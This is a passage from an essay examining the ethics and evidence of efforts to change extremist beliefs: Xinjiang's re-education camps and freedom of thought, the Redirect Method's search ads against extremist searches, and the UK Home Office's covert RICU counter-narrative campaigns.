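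Leaked documents support parts of their accounts. ICIJ's *UN reports China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang camps* describes police files with more than 5,000 photographs, including mugshots of about 2,900 Uyghur detainees and pictures of guards drilling in riot gear. One leaked directive ordered camp staff never to allow escapes. OHCHR checked the authenticity of several leaked documents and didn't base any finding on a leaked document alone.

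### China's account and what happened after 2019

The Chinese government says the camps were schools that taught Mandarin, law, job skills and deradicalization, respected the rights of the "trainees", and let people join or quit at any time. In December 2019 the head of the regional government announced that all the trainees had graduated. *Five key allegations in the UN's Xinjiang report* notes that China answered the UN assessment with a long rebuttal.

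The government's own documents contradict some of this. Its 2019 policy paper says that courts or officials decide who attends, which suggests that students weren't free to quit. Another leaked directive gave officials a script for students who came home from university and found their relatives gone. They were to say that the relatives were at a government training school and couldn't leave. One former detainee told OHCHR that before a foreign delegation came, camp staff made detainees practice saying that they went home every night.

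The government also says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist incidents since 2016, and that this shows its approach worked. But the large-scale detentions began in April 2017, after the attacks had stopped. The earlier policing campaign may have helped end the attacks, or fewer people may have been planning them. Detaining a tenth of a district's adults would also probably reduce most kinds of crime there for a while, regardless of what the detainees were taught.

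Some of the detainees who had "all graduated" may also have gone to prison rather than home. OHCHR found signs that the authorities had shifted from camps to ordinary prisons. In 2018 the number of criminal cases in Xinjiang was 25 percent above the average of the previous five years. In April 2021 Chinese officials discussed a database in which exiles and others had listed 12,050 victims. They said that 10,708 of these were real people and that courts had convicted 3,244 of them, or 30 percent, of terrorism or other crimes. The share in the whole population must be much lower, because relatives are more likely to list somebody who has disappeared than somebody who is at home. The officials gave no names or court decisions that would let families check these figures.

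OHCHR couldn't verify in 2022 that the camps had closed, and it warned that the laws behind them were still in place, so the government could open them again.

### The right to freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. A government may limit how people express a religion or belief if the limit is set by law and necessary to protect interests such as public safety or other people's rights. For example, it may ban a sermon that tells the congregation to burn down a police station. But it may not coerce people in ways that impair their freedom to have or adopt a belief. Shaheed, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion, explains in his 2021 report to the General Assembly, *The Freedom of Thought*, that this inner freedom is absolute and holds even in an emergency.

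China has signed but not ratified the covenant. According to OHCHR, China still must not do anything that would defeat the covenant's purpose, and customary international law also binds it to respect freedom of religion.

There are several reasons to protect a terrorist's beliefs absolutely, even though the state can restrict almost everything else about him. A belief that somebody keeps to himself doesn't hurt anyone, and if he starts buying chemicals for a bomb, the police can arrest him for that. A government that policed beliefs directly would also have to infer them from confessions, informers and signs such as beards, because it can't see what people think. And people need to be free to think that their government is wrong, including about who is an extremist.

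Opinions can still count as evidence of risk. If a prisoner tells a parole board that he will bomb another train as soon as he gets out, the board can reasonably keep him in prison for the rest of his sentence. It isn't punishing him for a belief, because a court sentenced him for a crime and he has said he will commit another. But if officials treat a belief as dangerous without such evidence, they can lock up almost anyone by calling him a risk.

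It is less clear when an attempt to change somebody's mind breaks the rule. Shaheed's report treats protection from having one's thoughts impermissibly altered as part of the right. The word "impermissibly" matters because teachers, preachers and advertisers alter people's thoughts every day, and nobody wants to ban them all. A cleric who visits a prisoner and argues with him about scripture isn't violating his freedom of thought, even if the prisoner ends up agreeing. But making the prisoner's release depend on his agreement looks like the coercion that Article 18 forbids.

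This suggests a fairly simple change to programs like the Saudi one. A prison could reward men for attending classes or learning a trade, and base release decisions on their behavior and any threats they have made, but not on which interpretation of the Qur'an they accept. Silke suspects that benefits do more than religious dialogue to make programs work. If so, the change might not make them much less effective. Some prisoners would still pretend to agree with the cleric to please him, but they would have less to gain by it.

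### If the camps had been comfortable and effective

Beatings, hunger and forced medication in the Xinjiang camps are a separate wrong from the detention, and would be just as wrong in an ordinary prison with no re-education program. Even without that abuse, and with good food, the camps would still have kept hundreds of innocent people in the Karakax district alone from going home because of a veil or a passport application. Al-Bajadi's four-month detention in a center with better facilities was wrong for the same reason. A bomber serving a fair sentence, though, would be in prison anyway, so the program does not wrong him by holding him there.

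More comfortable camps would still target a whole people. OHCHR found that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims may amount to crimes against humanity. The same communities also faced other pressures. The South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says* reports that the region's birth rate fell by 48.7 percent between 2017 and 2019, while sterilizations rose unusually sharply. When one Uyghur gives up praying, others can still practice their religion. But a more effective program would do more damage, because if officials get a large part of the population to stop praying and speak Mandarin, the people who still want to pray lose their congregations, and children may not learn their community's language.

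That leaves the aim of changing belief. It can't be wrong in itself, or it would be wrong for EXIT's counselors to discuss ideology with a client who had come to them for help. But detainees in the camps had to submit to it. A detainee can sing the songs and still think what he likes, but if the lessons work, he loses that freedom too. He may be grateful afterwards, like the people in China's promotional videos, but the treatment would have produced his gratitude, so it couldn't show that the government was right to treat him. EXIT's clients are often grateful too, and their gratitude is better evidence because they asked for help while they still held many of their old views.

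The best case for compulsory treatment involves a man who is certain to kill again. Suppose the state could either imprison him for life or give him six comfortable weeks of treatment that would change his mind and let him go home safely. Keeping him in prison to protect his freedom of thought sounds almost cruel, but the state could offer him the treatment without forcing it on him, and most people in his position would probably accept. If he refused, he would stay in prison and the public would still be safe. Forcing him would save money and perhaps improve his life, but neither is a good enough reason under Mill's harm principle. Compulsion in this case would be a much smaller wrong than what happened in Xinjiang, but the government would still need to be sure that it had the right man.

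## The Redirect Method: advertisements placed beside extremist searches

The Redirect Method uses paid ads to reach people who search Google for extremist material, such as neo-Nazi music. The ads lead to videos that argue against that material. Jigsaw, a unit within Google that works on threats to open societies, developed the method with Moonshot, a British company that works against violent extremism online. The people searching haven't asked anyone to change their minds, but nobody has detained them or reported them to the police either. The intervention is mild because they can ignore the ad and use the ordinary search results below it. But they may also click on the ad without knowing that somebody is trying to change their views.

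### From a search to a video

The idea grew out of interviews with people who had left Islamic State (ISIS). Jigsaw's *Info Interventions* gives the underlying hypothesis that arguments against an extremist ideology can still persuade people while they are looking into it.

The organizers begin with a list of search terms that suggest sympathy with a movement. For the pilot they chose supporters' slogans, questions about how to join ISIS, and searches for ISIS-related news, according to New Tactics' *The Redirect Method*. Looking for news about ISIS seems a weak sign of sympathy. A later American campaign had a stricter rule. According to the Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism*, a search for "The Turner Diaries", a white supremacist novel, brought up no ad, but a search for "Turner Diaries PDF" did, because the organizers took "PDF" as a sign that the person wanted to read the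 book.

Someone searching for an extremist PDF may be a student writing an essay. Moonshot concedes in a report on a later project that a Google search cannot establish a person's intent. The searches most worth catching may also be the hardest to interpret. The Washington Institute says that Dylann Roof, who carried out the 2015 massacre at a church in Charleston, may have found radicalizing material by searching for "black on white crime". People type those words for many reasons, and a campaign that targeted only searches about how to join the Ku Klux Klan would have missed him. Someone targeted by mistake sees one irrelevant ad, which is much less serious than a mistaken referral to Prevent, so the organizers can reasonably target more people than the police can.

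They then bid for space on the results page through Google's ordinary advertising system. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Google aims to disrupt the Islamic State propaganda machine* notes that advertisers compete to place their content next to search results. They word the ads to match what the searcher seems to want. International Business Times' *Google has a plan to stop aspiring Isis recruits from joining* quotes two ads from the pilot, "Is ISIS Legitimate?" and "Want to Join ISIS?"

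The ads lead to existing YouTube videos made by other people. In the pilot, these included secretly filmed footage of long lines outside food shops in Raqqa, then the ISIS capital, and interviews with defectors and imams. According to the Independent's *Google's battle to stop Isis from recruiting online*, the ads and playlists "look pro-Isis on the surface".

Moonshot's *Redirect Method Canada Final Report* (2021) shows what could happen when a Canadian types "Prepare for race war" into Google. The phrase is in Moonshot's database, so an ad appears above the ordinary results. It reads "Threats to your identity. Should you be worried?" and includes the words "decide for yourself". It is labeled "Ad" and shows YouTube's address, but it doesn't mention Moonshot or the Canadian government, which is paying for it. If he clicks, he gets a playlist of videos on themes such as the toxic culture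 inside extremist groups and the value of diversity in Canada. He can watch them, close the window, or go back and click on the neo-Nazi site he was looking for.

### What the campaigns achieved

Jigsaw and Moonshot ran the first project between August 2015 and March 2016, according to *The Redirect Method*, the Radicalisation Awareness Network's description of the method for practitioners in the European Union. The pilot campaign itself lasted eight weeks, and Jigsaw says it reached 320,000 people and showed them 500,000 minutes of video, about a minute and a half each.

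The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a case study of the method in 2018. As Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* summarizes it, people clicked on 3.2 percent of the ads against jihadist content and 2.2 percent of those against far-right content. The average for Google search ads was also 3.2 percent. People watched the videos for an average of 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist. RAND couldn't show whether the ads or videos changed what people believed or did.

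In 2019 Moonshot ran a campaign in every county of the United States with the Anti-Defamation League, which studies and opposes antisemitism and other extremism. The ads appeared over 200,000 times between May and November. They drew over 4,000 clicks from people searching for white supremacist material and over 500 from people searching for Islamist material. Together, these clicks came from roughly 2.3 percent of the ads' appearances, close to the 2.39 percent click rate Moonshot reports for its American campaigns. The Canadian program ran from February 2019 to March 2020.

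| | United States, 2019 | Canada, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Times an ad appeared | Over 200,000 | 171,382 |
| Clicks | Over 4,500 | 2,583 |
| Click rate | About 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Total viewing time | About 101 hours | 58 hours |
| Viewing time per click | About 80 seconds | About 80 seconds |

Moonshot describes the 171,382 as Google users, but the figure is the number of times an ad appeared, so someone who searched ten times could be counted ten times.

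These are small numbers for two large countries. Public Safety Canada's *Canada Redirect*, the public record of the grant, lists its value as about C$1.56 million, or about C$600 per click. The grant also paid for other work, including the keyword databases and a study of what Canadian extremists search for. Even so, a government that mainly wanted to change people's minds might get more for its money by hiring a few extra counselors.

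### Why clicks don't show a change of mind

Someone who clicks on the ad "Want to Join ISIS?" hasn't yet seen the campaign's material against ISIS. The click shows that the ad interested him, perhaps because he wants to join. The more an ad resembles propaganda, the more likely it is to attract people who want propaganda, so a high click rate may only mean that they mistook the ad for it.

Viewing time is slightly better evidence, but the Washington Institute admits that the organizers of the American campaign don't know whether people were "hate watching" the videos. The Institute suggests that viewers could otherwise have spent the time on extremist content. They could have, but the average was only 80 seconds, and the extremist content is still there afterwards. The average also doesn't show how viewing time varied. If most people left at once and a few watched for half an hour, the campaign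 may have done more good than if everyone had stayed for 80 seconds.

The figures can also look better than they are. After a gunman attacked El Paso, Texas, during the American campaign, the ads placed beside white supremacist searches appeared 104 percent more often. Watch time for one playlist rose by 224 percent, and the Washington Institute concluded that demand for counter-messages had grown faster than demand for extremist content. But clicks rose by only 59 percent, so the share of ads that people clicked on fell by about a fifth. Perhaps many of the new searchers were reporters and other people who had just heard the news.

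A field experiment on X (formerly Twitter) shows that an ad can attract more clicks without getting many people to act. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) tested four ads on people who followed accounts that spread health misinformation. The ads asked them to follow a better source, either the main American public health agency or a health influencer. An agency ad that appealed to people's sense of independence drew significantly more clicks than the others. But few people followed the suggested accounts whichever ad they saw, and the experimenters concluded that the ads weren't cost-effective.

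RAND suggested comparing what people post online before and after they see an ad. That would require following them around, and the Government of Canada's *Federal support for innovative online initiative to prevent radicalization to violence* (2018) assured the public that the method "does not profile or track individuals". The promise makes the ads more acceptable, but it also makes them hard to test. (Moonshot's Canadian report does get uncomfortably close to individuals. It traces three searches praising the murderer Elliot Rodger to one Toronto postal area, and points out that a university is there.)

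### Counting people who ask for help

Another of RAND's suggestions avoids most of this problem. An ad can give people something to do, such as contacting a counselor, and the organizers can count how many do it. Moonshot's *Countering Radicalization to Violence in Ontario and Quebec* describes a pilot that did this in 2021 and 2022 by advertising counseling to people who were looking at far-right material or videos for incels, men who are bitter about being unable to find a partner and often blame women for it. The ads appealed to feelings such as loneliness and anger, and led to the counselors' own websites, which promised confidential support without judgment.

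The ads appeared 44,508 times, and 786 people visited the sites. Of these, 22 started a conversation with a counselor, and four registered and stayed in touch for several months. At least one person who had talked about violent impulses found what Moonshot calls positive, hopeful alternatives. Counselors said not everyone who got in touch was at high risk. Only 65 of the 786 visitors had come from influential incel channels or high-risk searches.

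Only four people came from the 44,508 ads, but they had agreed to talk to somebody for months, which is much better evidence of interest in change than watching 80 seconds of video. The advertising could also have brought in more people than the services could handle. One team said it couldn't have supported all 15 of its clients if they had sent messages on the same day. Public Safety Canada has continued to fund this kind of work, extending a Moonshot program for far-right and incel audiences in five provinces until November 30, 2026, and raising its funding to C$2.43 million.

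Organizers can also vary the message at random to see which version leads more people to seek help. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, the part of the internet that hides its users' identities. When people searched for child sexual abuse material, Ahmia showed them one of eight warnings or a neutral message. Each message had its own scheduled days, and on every tenth day Ahmia chose among them at random. The content of the warning affected help-seeking. Ahmia bans these searches, so its users saw a warning instead of an offer alongside their results, but the same comparison would work for extremism.

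### Experiments on counter-narratives

The videos may not persuade the searchers who watch them. In *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 886 American Muslims to read one of nine short messages against ISIS or a neutral text about political systems. Each message came from an ISIS defector, an imam or the US government, and criticized ISIS on political grounds (its leaders are selfish liars), on social grounds (it destroys schools and hospitals), or with a verse from the Qur'an.

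On average, the messages slightly reduced support for ISIS. The defector's political message worked best, lowering support by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. But Bélanger and colleagues were mainly interested in people with a high "need for closure", a strong dislike of uncertainty that earlier research had linked to extremism. They expected these people to react against a message that seemed to threaten their freedom to think as they liked. Five of the nine messages appeared to backfire among them, including all three that quoted the Qur'an. The pilot playlists also included imams explaining that ISIS had misread Islam.

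This study is a reason for caution, but it isn't strong enough to settle the matter. It measured need for closure with only two questions, one of which asked whether people enjoyed a structured way of life, as many harmless people do. In the follow-up tests, support for ISIS tended to rise with need for closure among people who read these five messages, but not among those who read the neutral text. The tests didn't directly compare support among high-risk readers of a message with support among similar readers of the neutral text. About half of the participants had postgraduate degrees. Average support for ISIS was 3 on a scale that starts at 1, which is so high for American Muslims that some participants may have answered carelessly.

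The evidence from campaigns outside the laboratory is little better. *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) found 30 evaluations of 25 campaigns, but only three of the evaluations directly measured attitudes to extremism. Two of these found no significant change and the other found mixed effects. One, a trial in 132 villages, found that a radio drama made listeners slightly less willing to justify violence but didn't change their attitudes to extremism. In another, readers agreed with the campaign's messages more than the control group did, but their agreement wasn't significantly linked to their extremism. Many of the campaigns also seem to have reached people who already opposed extremist violence.

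*Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies. According to the summary of its results in *PROTOCOL*, the published plan for a later review, counter-narratives had a small effect on risk factors such as hostility to other groups but didn't clearly reduce people's intention to act violently. Direct persuasion also prompted resistance. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* warns that there are still too few good studies to reach a firm conclusion.

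None of these studies tested the Redirect Method, which could work better or worse than they suggest. Its viewers choose to click, so they might be less resistant than people who have to read a message for an experiment. But someone who clicks on what looks like an ISIS video and gets a lecture from an imam may feel tricked. A sensible approach would start with defectors talking about how ISIS exploited them, and test religious videos on a small scale before showing them to thousands of people who may already be considering violence.

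### YouTube and Facebook

YouTube built the method into its own search in 2017. People who searched for certain terms would see a playlist of videos debunking recruiters' claims. YouTube planned to judge the results by how much people engaged with the videos, according to International Business Times' *YouTube rolls out Redirect Method to combat extremist searches on its platform*. This measure had the same weakness as Moonshot's.

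In April 2018, researchers searched YouTube for four of the method's terms that signaled support for ISIS. Of the 710 videos they reviewed in the results, 53, or about 7 percent, contained violent extremism or extremist propaganda, according to CBS News' *Researchers*. A playlist doesn't remove other videos, so these results don't show that the Redirect Method failed at its own task. But a viewer who finished a counter-message could still find propaganda nearby. Treacy and colleagues cite a study which found that counter-messages and extremist videos share topics and keywords, so a platform may link one to the other.

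*New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* describes a Facebook "get-help" feature that responds to white supremacist and neo-Nazi searches by directing users to organizations that help people leave, rather than to a playlist. In the United States, these have included Life After Hate. This is easier to defend than an ambiguous video ad because the user can see that he is being offered help to leave, as he could with EXIT-Deutschland's T-shirts once the first wash revealed their message. But people generally use Facebook under their own names, so someone who searches there for a neo-Nazi group gives the company more information about himself than Moonshot gets from a Google ad.

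Facebook also tested counter-messages on people who had engaged with Islamist terrorist content. It used A/B tests, which compare what different groups of users do after seeing different material. Moonshot's campaigns had no such comparison. A platform can run these tests because it already records what its users do, and that recording is also why many people would be uneasy about them.

### The Beau of the Fifth Column video

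In the fall of 2020, Moonshot and the ADL ran another American campaign, aimed at people searching for armed groups and conspiracy theories. One of its videos came from Beau of the Fifth Column, the YouTube persona of the journalist Justin King. *Effort to stem online extremism accidentally pushed people toward an anarchist* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) reported that more than 600 people may have watched it after searching for content about armed groups.

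King had a criminal record, considered anarchy an ideal, and had written in 2017 that people must be capable of greater violence than would-be tyrants. Many people found some of his statements antisemitic. King told the newspaper that he wasn't antisemitic or an extremist, and that his anarchism didn't involve throwing rocks at police officers. Moonshot learned about his past from an anonymous complaint and admitted that its vetting had failed. Representative Morgan Griffith criticized Google's chief executive over the campaign at a congressional hearing, and afterwards asked who vets the people who do the vetting.

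The clip sounds fairly harmless. It was about the suspicion that armed Black men face from the police, and it included a call for people of all races to work together. Moonshot's co-founder Ross Frenett said the company was comfortable with speakers who had "checkered histories" as long as it knew about them. That is reasonable, since programs like EXIT also rely on people with violent pasts. But a viewer who liked the clip could watch the rest of King's channel, and Moonshot hadn't checked King's background well enough to know what the viewer might find there.

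Nobody had asked King, either. He said he would have agreed, but he was worried about Moonshot showing his face to people it thought could be violent. Existing videos are cheap to use and feature speakers viewers may find believable, but using them can put those speakers in danger. Asking the speakers first would be an easy improvement.

### Ordinary advertising and the hidden purpose

The designers compare their ads to ordinary advertising. *Pilot Study Suggests Online Media Literacy Programming Reduces Belief in False News* (2021), which describes a use of the method in Indonesia, gives the example of a vacuum cleaner company that bids for ad space beside searches for cleaning products. Moonshot's *The Redirect Method* makes the same comparison without this example.

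The comparison with ordinary advertising is a good defense of the targeting. Most people put up with ads they didn't ask for. If a company may use someone's searches to show him ads for vacuum cleaners, it is hard to see why a charity may not use them to show him reasons not to join a militia. These searchers are already being courted by recruiters, and Mill would let anyone try to persuade them.

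The comparison with ordinary advertising is a weaker defense of the wording. A vacuum cleaner ad shows a vacuum cleaner, and the shopper knows that the company wants his money, so he can discount its claims. Sponsors who ask a reader whether he should worry about threats to his identity, and tell him to decide for himself, don't disclose that they have already chosen an answer. "Is ISIS Legitimate?" is a fair title for a video arguing that it isn't, but "Want to Join ISIS?" is more misleading because it suggests to someone who does want to join that the link will help him.

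The Los Angeles Times called the original idea a "bait-and-switch". Moonshot rejects that approach because people leave quickly when a video isn't what they were looking for. In 2018 it revised the method to match videos more closely to each search, so someone looking for a white-power band might now get a video about music. The change was meant to keep viewers watching, and it doesn't make the method's purpose any clearer. The "Threats to your identity" ad came after the revision, and a closely matched video may even make the purpose harder to notice. When Moonshot tested more closely tailored ads and playlists in Canada, viewing didn't increase significantly.

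An ad like this hides its purpose to get the click, which is slightly manipulative. The deception is brief, and afterwards a speaker gives his reasons openly to a viewer who can leave at any time. But EXIT's T-shirt eventually revealed EXIT's name, whereas a viewer of the playlist may never find out who chose the videos or paid for them. Unlike some governments that have kept their own campaigns secret, the Canadian government published its grant, but a person who clicks on the ad has no reason to look it up.

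Being open about who is behind the ads might not reduce clicks much. In Ontario and Quebec, ads for a counseling service drew visits at a rate of about 1.8 percent, slightly above the 1.5 percent click rate of the earlier Canadian campaign. The two projects differed in their platforms, dates and audiences, so this isn't a fair test, but Moonshot could easily run one by adding its name to half of its ads. Hiding the sponsor can also backfire. In five of the studies that Treacy and colleagues reviewed, viewers expressed anger or mistrust toward the sponsors or channels behind a campaign. The playlist page could at least include a note on who chose the videos and why. Knowing this wouldn't harm people who had already clicked, and it would help them judge the videos.

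### Other harms

The Radicalisation Awareness Network reports that Moonshot has used the method in more than 39 countries, with over a million keywords. The targets include violent misogyny, disinformation, child sexual abuse, organized crime and irregular migration. Offering help to someone searching for images of child abuse is at least as easy to defend as the original ads against ISIS, because every such image involves a victim.

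Redirection is harder to justify for disinformation, because people disagree about what counts as false and a mistaken belief often hurts nobody. It is harder still to justify for irregular migration. Someone searching for a way across a border usually isn't planning to hurt anyone, and he may be fleeing violence himself. An accurate warning about smugglers could save his life, and he would probably be glad to have it. But a government that wanted fewer arrivals and secretly paid for videos to discourage him would be serving its own interests while appearing to look after his, and it couldn't justify hiding its role as a way to prevent violence.

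## Secret government counter-narratives: the UK's Research, Information and Communications Unit

Canada published its grant for the Redirect Method, but the British Home Office hid its role in a much larger effort. Its Research, Information and Communications Unit (RICU) paid for websites, films, leaflets and social media pages that seemed to come from charities, community groups or a news company. Journalists and a Muslim advocacy group exposed much of this from 2016 on.

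RICU began in 2007 as part of Prevent and at first worked much like a press office. Some of its staff later found a more ambitious model in Frances Stonor Saunders's *Who Paid the Piper?*, according to Middle East Eye's *How a book on Cold War propaganda inspired British counter-terror campaign*. The book describes how the CIA and a British body called the Information Research Department secretly used writers, artists and magazines against communism. Saunders meant it as a warning about propaganda, but some people at RICU treated it as a manual. Civil servants had taken it up after hearing that Gordon Brown, the new prime minister, was reading it.

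Richard Chalk, who had worked on covert propaganda in Iraq for a public relations firm under contract to the Pentagon and the CIA, became head of RICU in 2012. The unit hired psychologists, anthropologists and digital marketers, and a London company called Breakthrough Media produced most of its messages. The intended audience was "British Muslims, particularly males, aged 15 to 39". RICU's Home Office funding rose from £3.66 million in 2008–09 to £16.1 million in 2017–18. According to The New Arab's *Cameron's covert propaganda campaign should alarm us all*, RICU reached people using demographic data and, like the Redirect Method, their search terms.

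### Help for Syria

Between 2013 and 2016, RICU ran a campaign called Help for Syria through Breakthrough. Internal documents gave its aim as reducing young Muslims' desire to travel to Syria. Through a website, a Facebook page, a YouTube channel and a Twitter feed, it encouraged people who wanted to help Syrian civilians to give money instead of joining an aid convoy or going to Syria to do humanitarian work. Three Muslim charities had ostensibly launched it, according to Middle East Eye's *UK government 'running covert counter-extremism propaganda campaign'*.

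The campaign's staff also ran stalls at universities, where they talked to more than 10,000 students, and delivered leaflets to 760,000 homes. They didn't tell any of these people that the government was behind the campaign. A student who was thinking of going to Syria might have said so at a stall, believing he was talking to a charity worker. Middle East Eye doesn't report that the staff passed on anything students told them, but the student might have chosen his words differently if he had known they were working for a counter-terrorism unit.

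The advice was mostly sensible. An untrained 19-year-old isn't much use in a war zone, and the money for his airfare could buy medical supplies instead. But a charity and a counter-terrorism unit have different reasons for giving this advice. If a trained nurse had asked at the stall whether she should go, a charity might have encouraged her, while RICU's aim gave the staff a reason to discourage her. She couldn't have taken that reason into account because she wouldn't have known about it.

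Very few of the people the campaign reached can have needed persuading not to travel. Hundreds of British people were traveling to Syria and Iraq in those years, while Help for Syria reached over 1.1 million Facebook users a week. A leaflet does little harm to people who were never going to travel, but the government was deceiving them too. The published figures count only the people reached, so they can't show whether the campaign kept anyone at home.

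Breakthrough didn't tell its partners much either. It approached three charities about the website and offered them publicity, help with the media and money for events. A former employee of one charity said the company refused to say who was funding the project. The charities fell out with Breakthrough over the message and stopped answering its emails.

The campaign's real origin became public in May 2016, when CAGE, a civil liberties group that focuses on Muslim communities, published a report naming the groups and campaigns involved, and the Guardian published its own findings. In an article for TNI, a research and advocacy institute, the investigators said they had spent almost a year on the subject. Some clues were already public. A minister had told Parliament in 2014 about workshops that his department ran with RICU and Breakthrough, and a Breakthrough employee had written in a since-deleted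 blog post that everyone who joined the company had to sign the Official Secrets Act.

### This Is Woke

The government kept using hidden campaigns after 2016. In 2019 a new Facebook page and Instagram feed called This Is Woke claimed to be the work of a "media/news company". The name comes from an African American expression for staying alert to racial injustice. Middle East Eye's *'This Is Woke'* revealed that Breakthrough, recently renamed Zinc Network, had made the content for the Home Office's counter-terrorism office, which includes RICU.

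Much of the content had nothing to do with terrorism. Some videos were about icebergs and pangolins, and in others young people sat on a sofa discussing veganism and dating apps. Others covered wearing the hijab and extremism. The most popular, "It's time to hold extremism to account for terrorism, not Islam", had 1.7 million views, according to Middle East Eye. BBC News' *Home Office role in 'Woke' Muslim social network revealed* says that people shared it more than 1.7 million times, which is probably a mistake, because the network had only about 75,000 followers.

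One discussion was about fake news, and a young panelist observed that online "we can never know who the source is".

Several people who knew about the project confirmed Breakthrough's role to Middle East Eye, which then requested documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Home Office said it had some but that releasing them would harm national security. It later confirmed its involvement to BBC News.

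Some of the people in the videos hadn't known whom they were working for. Asad Dhunna, a marketing consultant, said Breakthrough told him it had government contracts but didn't explicitly mention Prevent. He said he would have "asked a lot more questions" if it had. Elif Kalin appeared in the hijab video after a team approached women on a London campus. She said the team described it as a film for International Women's Day and didn't mention Prevent.

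The deception was arguably worse for these participants than for the viewers, who lost only a few minutes. Kalin may have meant what she said about the hijab, but she hadn't agreed to say it for Prevent, a counter-terrorism program that many British Muslims distrust. Her face became part of that program, and her friends might assume she had agreed to it.

### The Home Office's defense

The main argument for secrecy is that the campaigns wouldn't work without it. Breakthrough wrote that messages attributed to the state were "highly unlikely to have any credibility among these audiences". Mortimer (2016) reported in *UK government running 'covert' propaganda campaign to stop Muslims joining Isis* that one former minister thought it "naive" to suppose the government could publish such material openly.

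The experiment by Bélanger and colleagues offers some evidence that the messenger matters, since an ISIS defector's political message worked best. But using a defector as the messenger doesn't require hiding who paid for the film. Breakthrough's prediction was about messages that people attribute to the state, and a film that a Muslim group makes with a declared grant falls somewhere between a state message and an independent one. RICU could have tested the effect of disclosure by showing the same film with and without a line about its funding.

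The Home Office also said the work involved vulnerable communities, and its "guiding principle" was whether the groups were happy to talk publicly about what they did. Breakthrough also let each group decide whether to disclose the government's support. The safety concern is fair, because people who criticize ISIS may get threats, and more of them if ISIS supporters learn that the Home Office is helping them. But they can weigh that risk only if they know about the Home Office's role, and Kalin says nobody had told her.

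Its defenders can add that the speakers were sincere. In 2015 the Federation of Muslim Organisations in Leicester fronted a campaign called Fightback Starts Here. A federation spokesman told the Guardian that Prevent was top-down while this campaign came from the grassroots. Another spokesman, Luman Ali, later told Middle East Eye that Breakthrough had approached the federation, and had funded and organized the campaign. He was unapologetic, saying that the federation opposed all forms of extremism and had received no money.

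There is no reason to doubt the federation's sincerity, but it is less certain how free the groups were. They told the Guardian that they kept editorial control, but in internal documents RICU claimed the final say. Statewatch's *UK 'grassroots' anti-extremism campaign produced by Home Office* notes that a Home Office catalogue from March 2015 lists another supposedly grassroots campaign, #MakingAStand, as a "RICU Product". The catalogue carried the words "Not for public discourse". *Written evidence submitted by Professor David Miller and Dr Narzanin Massoumi* made a similar argument to Parliament about two more groups, Inspire and FAST, which had close links to RICU.

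The campaigns would be dishonest even with complete editorial freedom. Suppose two of a city's ten Muslim groups agree with the government about extremism. If the government secretly pays for films, websites and publicity for those two, a teenager looking online may conclude that most local Muslims think as they do. The speakers are sincere, but he overestimates how many people agree with them. RICU seems to have done something like this in December 2013, after BBC radio interviewed the Islamist activist Anjem Choudary. By the end of the day, Muslims were denouncing him and the BBC in a series of short films on YouTube. The films would have looked like a spontaneous public reaction, but several of the speakers worked with Prevent.

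### The critics' replies

The human rights lawyer Imran Khan argued that the government needs Muslims' trust if it wants them to listen, and that it can't earn that trust by deceiving them. One former minister who supported the project had the same worry. CAGE's *The Home Office is creating mistrust within Muslim civil society* (2016) blamed the government for drawing British Muslim organizations into its campaigns. Ben Hayes, who co-wrote the earlier CAGE report, thought the damage would extend to every charity and community group, because people would wonder which were really independent.

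A later case suggests he was right to worry. SuperSisters, a website for young Muslim women, took a grant from a different Home Office counter-extremism fund. Religion News Service's *Website aimed at British Muslim women funded by UK anti-extremism program* (2019) reported that readers and even staff were angry when they found out. In BBC News' *Muslim website defends Home Office funding*, the site said it had kept "full independent control" of its content and apologized for not being more open. Its claim of independence may well have been true, but readers who had just learned about the grant had little reason to believe it.

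CAGE also accused the government of covertly engineering its citizens' thoughts. That accusation goes too far, because people who got a leaflet, unlike the detainees in Xinjiang, could throw it away, argue with it or read something else. But Mill's defense of persuasion depends on listeners being able to judge what they hear, and to do that they often need to know who is speaking.

### Hidden authors, hidden purposes and false statements

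A campaign can hide who is behind it, hide its purpose, or make false claims. Campaigns often combine these, but some do only one. If the Leicester federation had written its own campaign against extremism without disclosing a grant, it would have hidden only a backer. If the Home Office had posted animal videos under its own logo to attract young Muslims for later messages about extremism, it would have hidden only its purpose.

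Help for Syria hid who was behind it and what it was for. Readers thought charities were trying to help Syrians, when a counter-terrorism unit was trying to keep young men from leaving Britain. This Is Woke hid the same two facts and also called itself a news company. That description was false in the sense its readers would have understood, because a contractor made the page for the Home Office's counter-terrorism office.

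British propagandists had gone much further in the past. Cormac's *UK "Black" Productions* covers about 350 operations between 1951 and 1975 in which Britain used forged documents and invented groups, mainly against Soviet activity in Africa and Asia. Readers could not question an invented group. The Leicester federation was a real organization that agreed with what it published, so a reader who doubted it could have written to it and got an honest answer about its opinions, if not about who had organized the campaign.

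False statements of fact are usually the worst of these, because a listener who believes them can reason carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. A hidden author matters less when people can check the message for themselves. Anyone who doubted that Syria was dangerous could look at the news. But if a website says that ordinary Muslims have come together to reject extremism, the claim is partly about who organized the campaign. A reader who doesn't know that a government contractor organized it will take the campaign as evidence of a popular movement that may not exist.

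### The publicity test

Another way to judge a hidden influence is the publicity test, which treats an influence as suspect if it would fail once its targets knew about it. Honest argument passes easily. If a mentor tells a boy that he wants him to leave a violent group because two of its members are dead and another is in prison, the boy knows what the mentor is trying to do, and knowing it doesn't weaken the mentor's reasons.

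RICU's campaigns fail the test by their own contractor's account. The contractor, Breakthrough, kept quiet about the Home Office's involvement and predicted that exposure would damage the campaign, so the campaign was designed to rely partly on the audience's ignorance.

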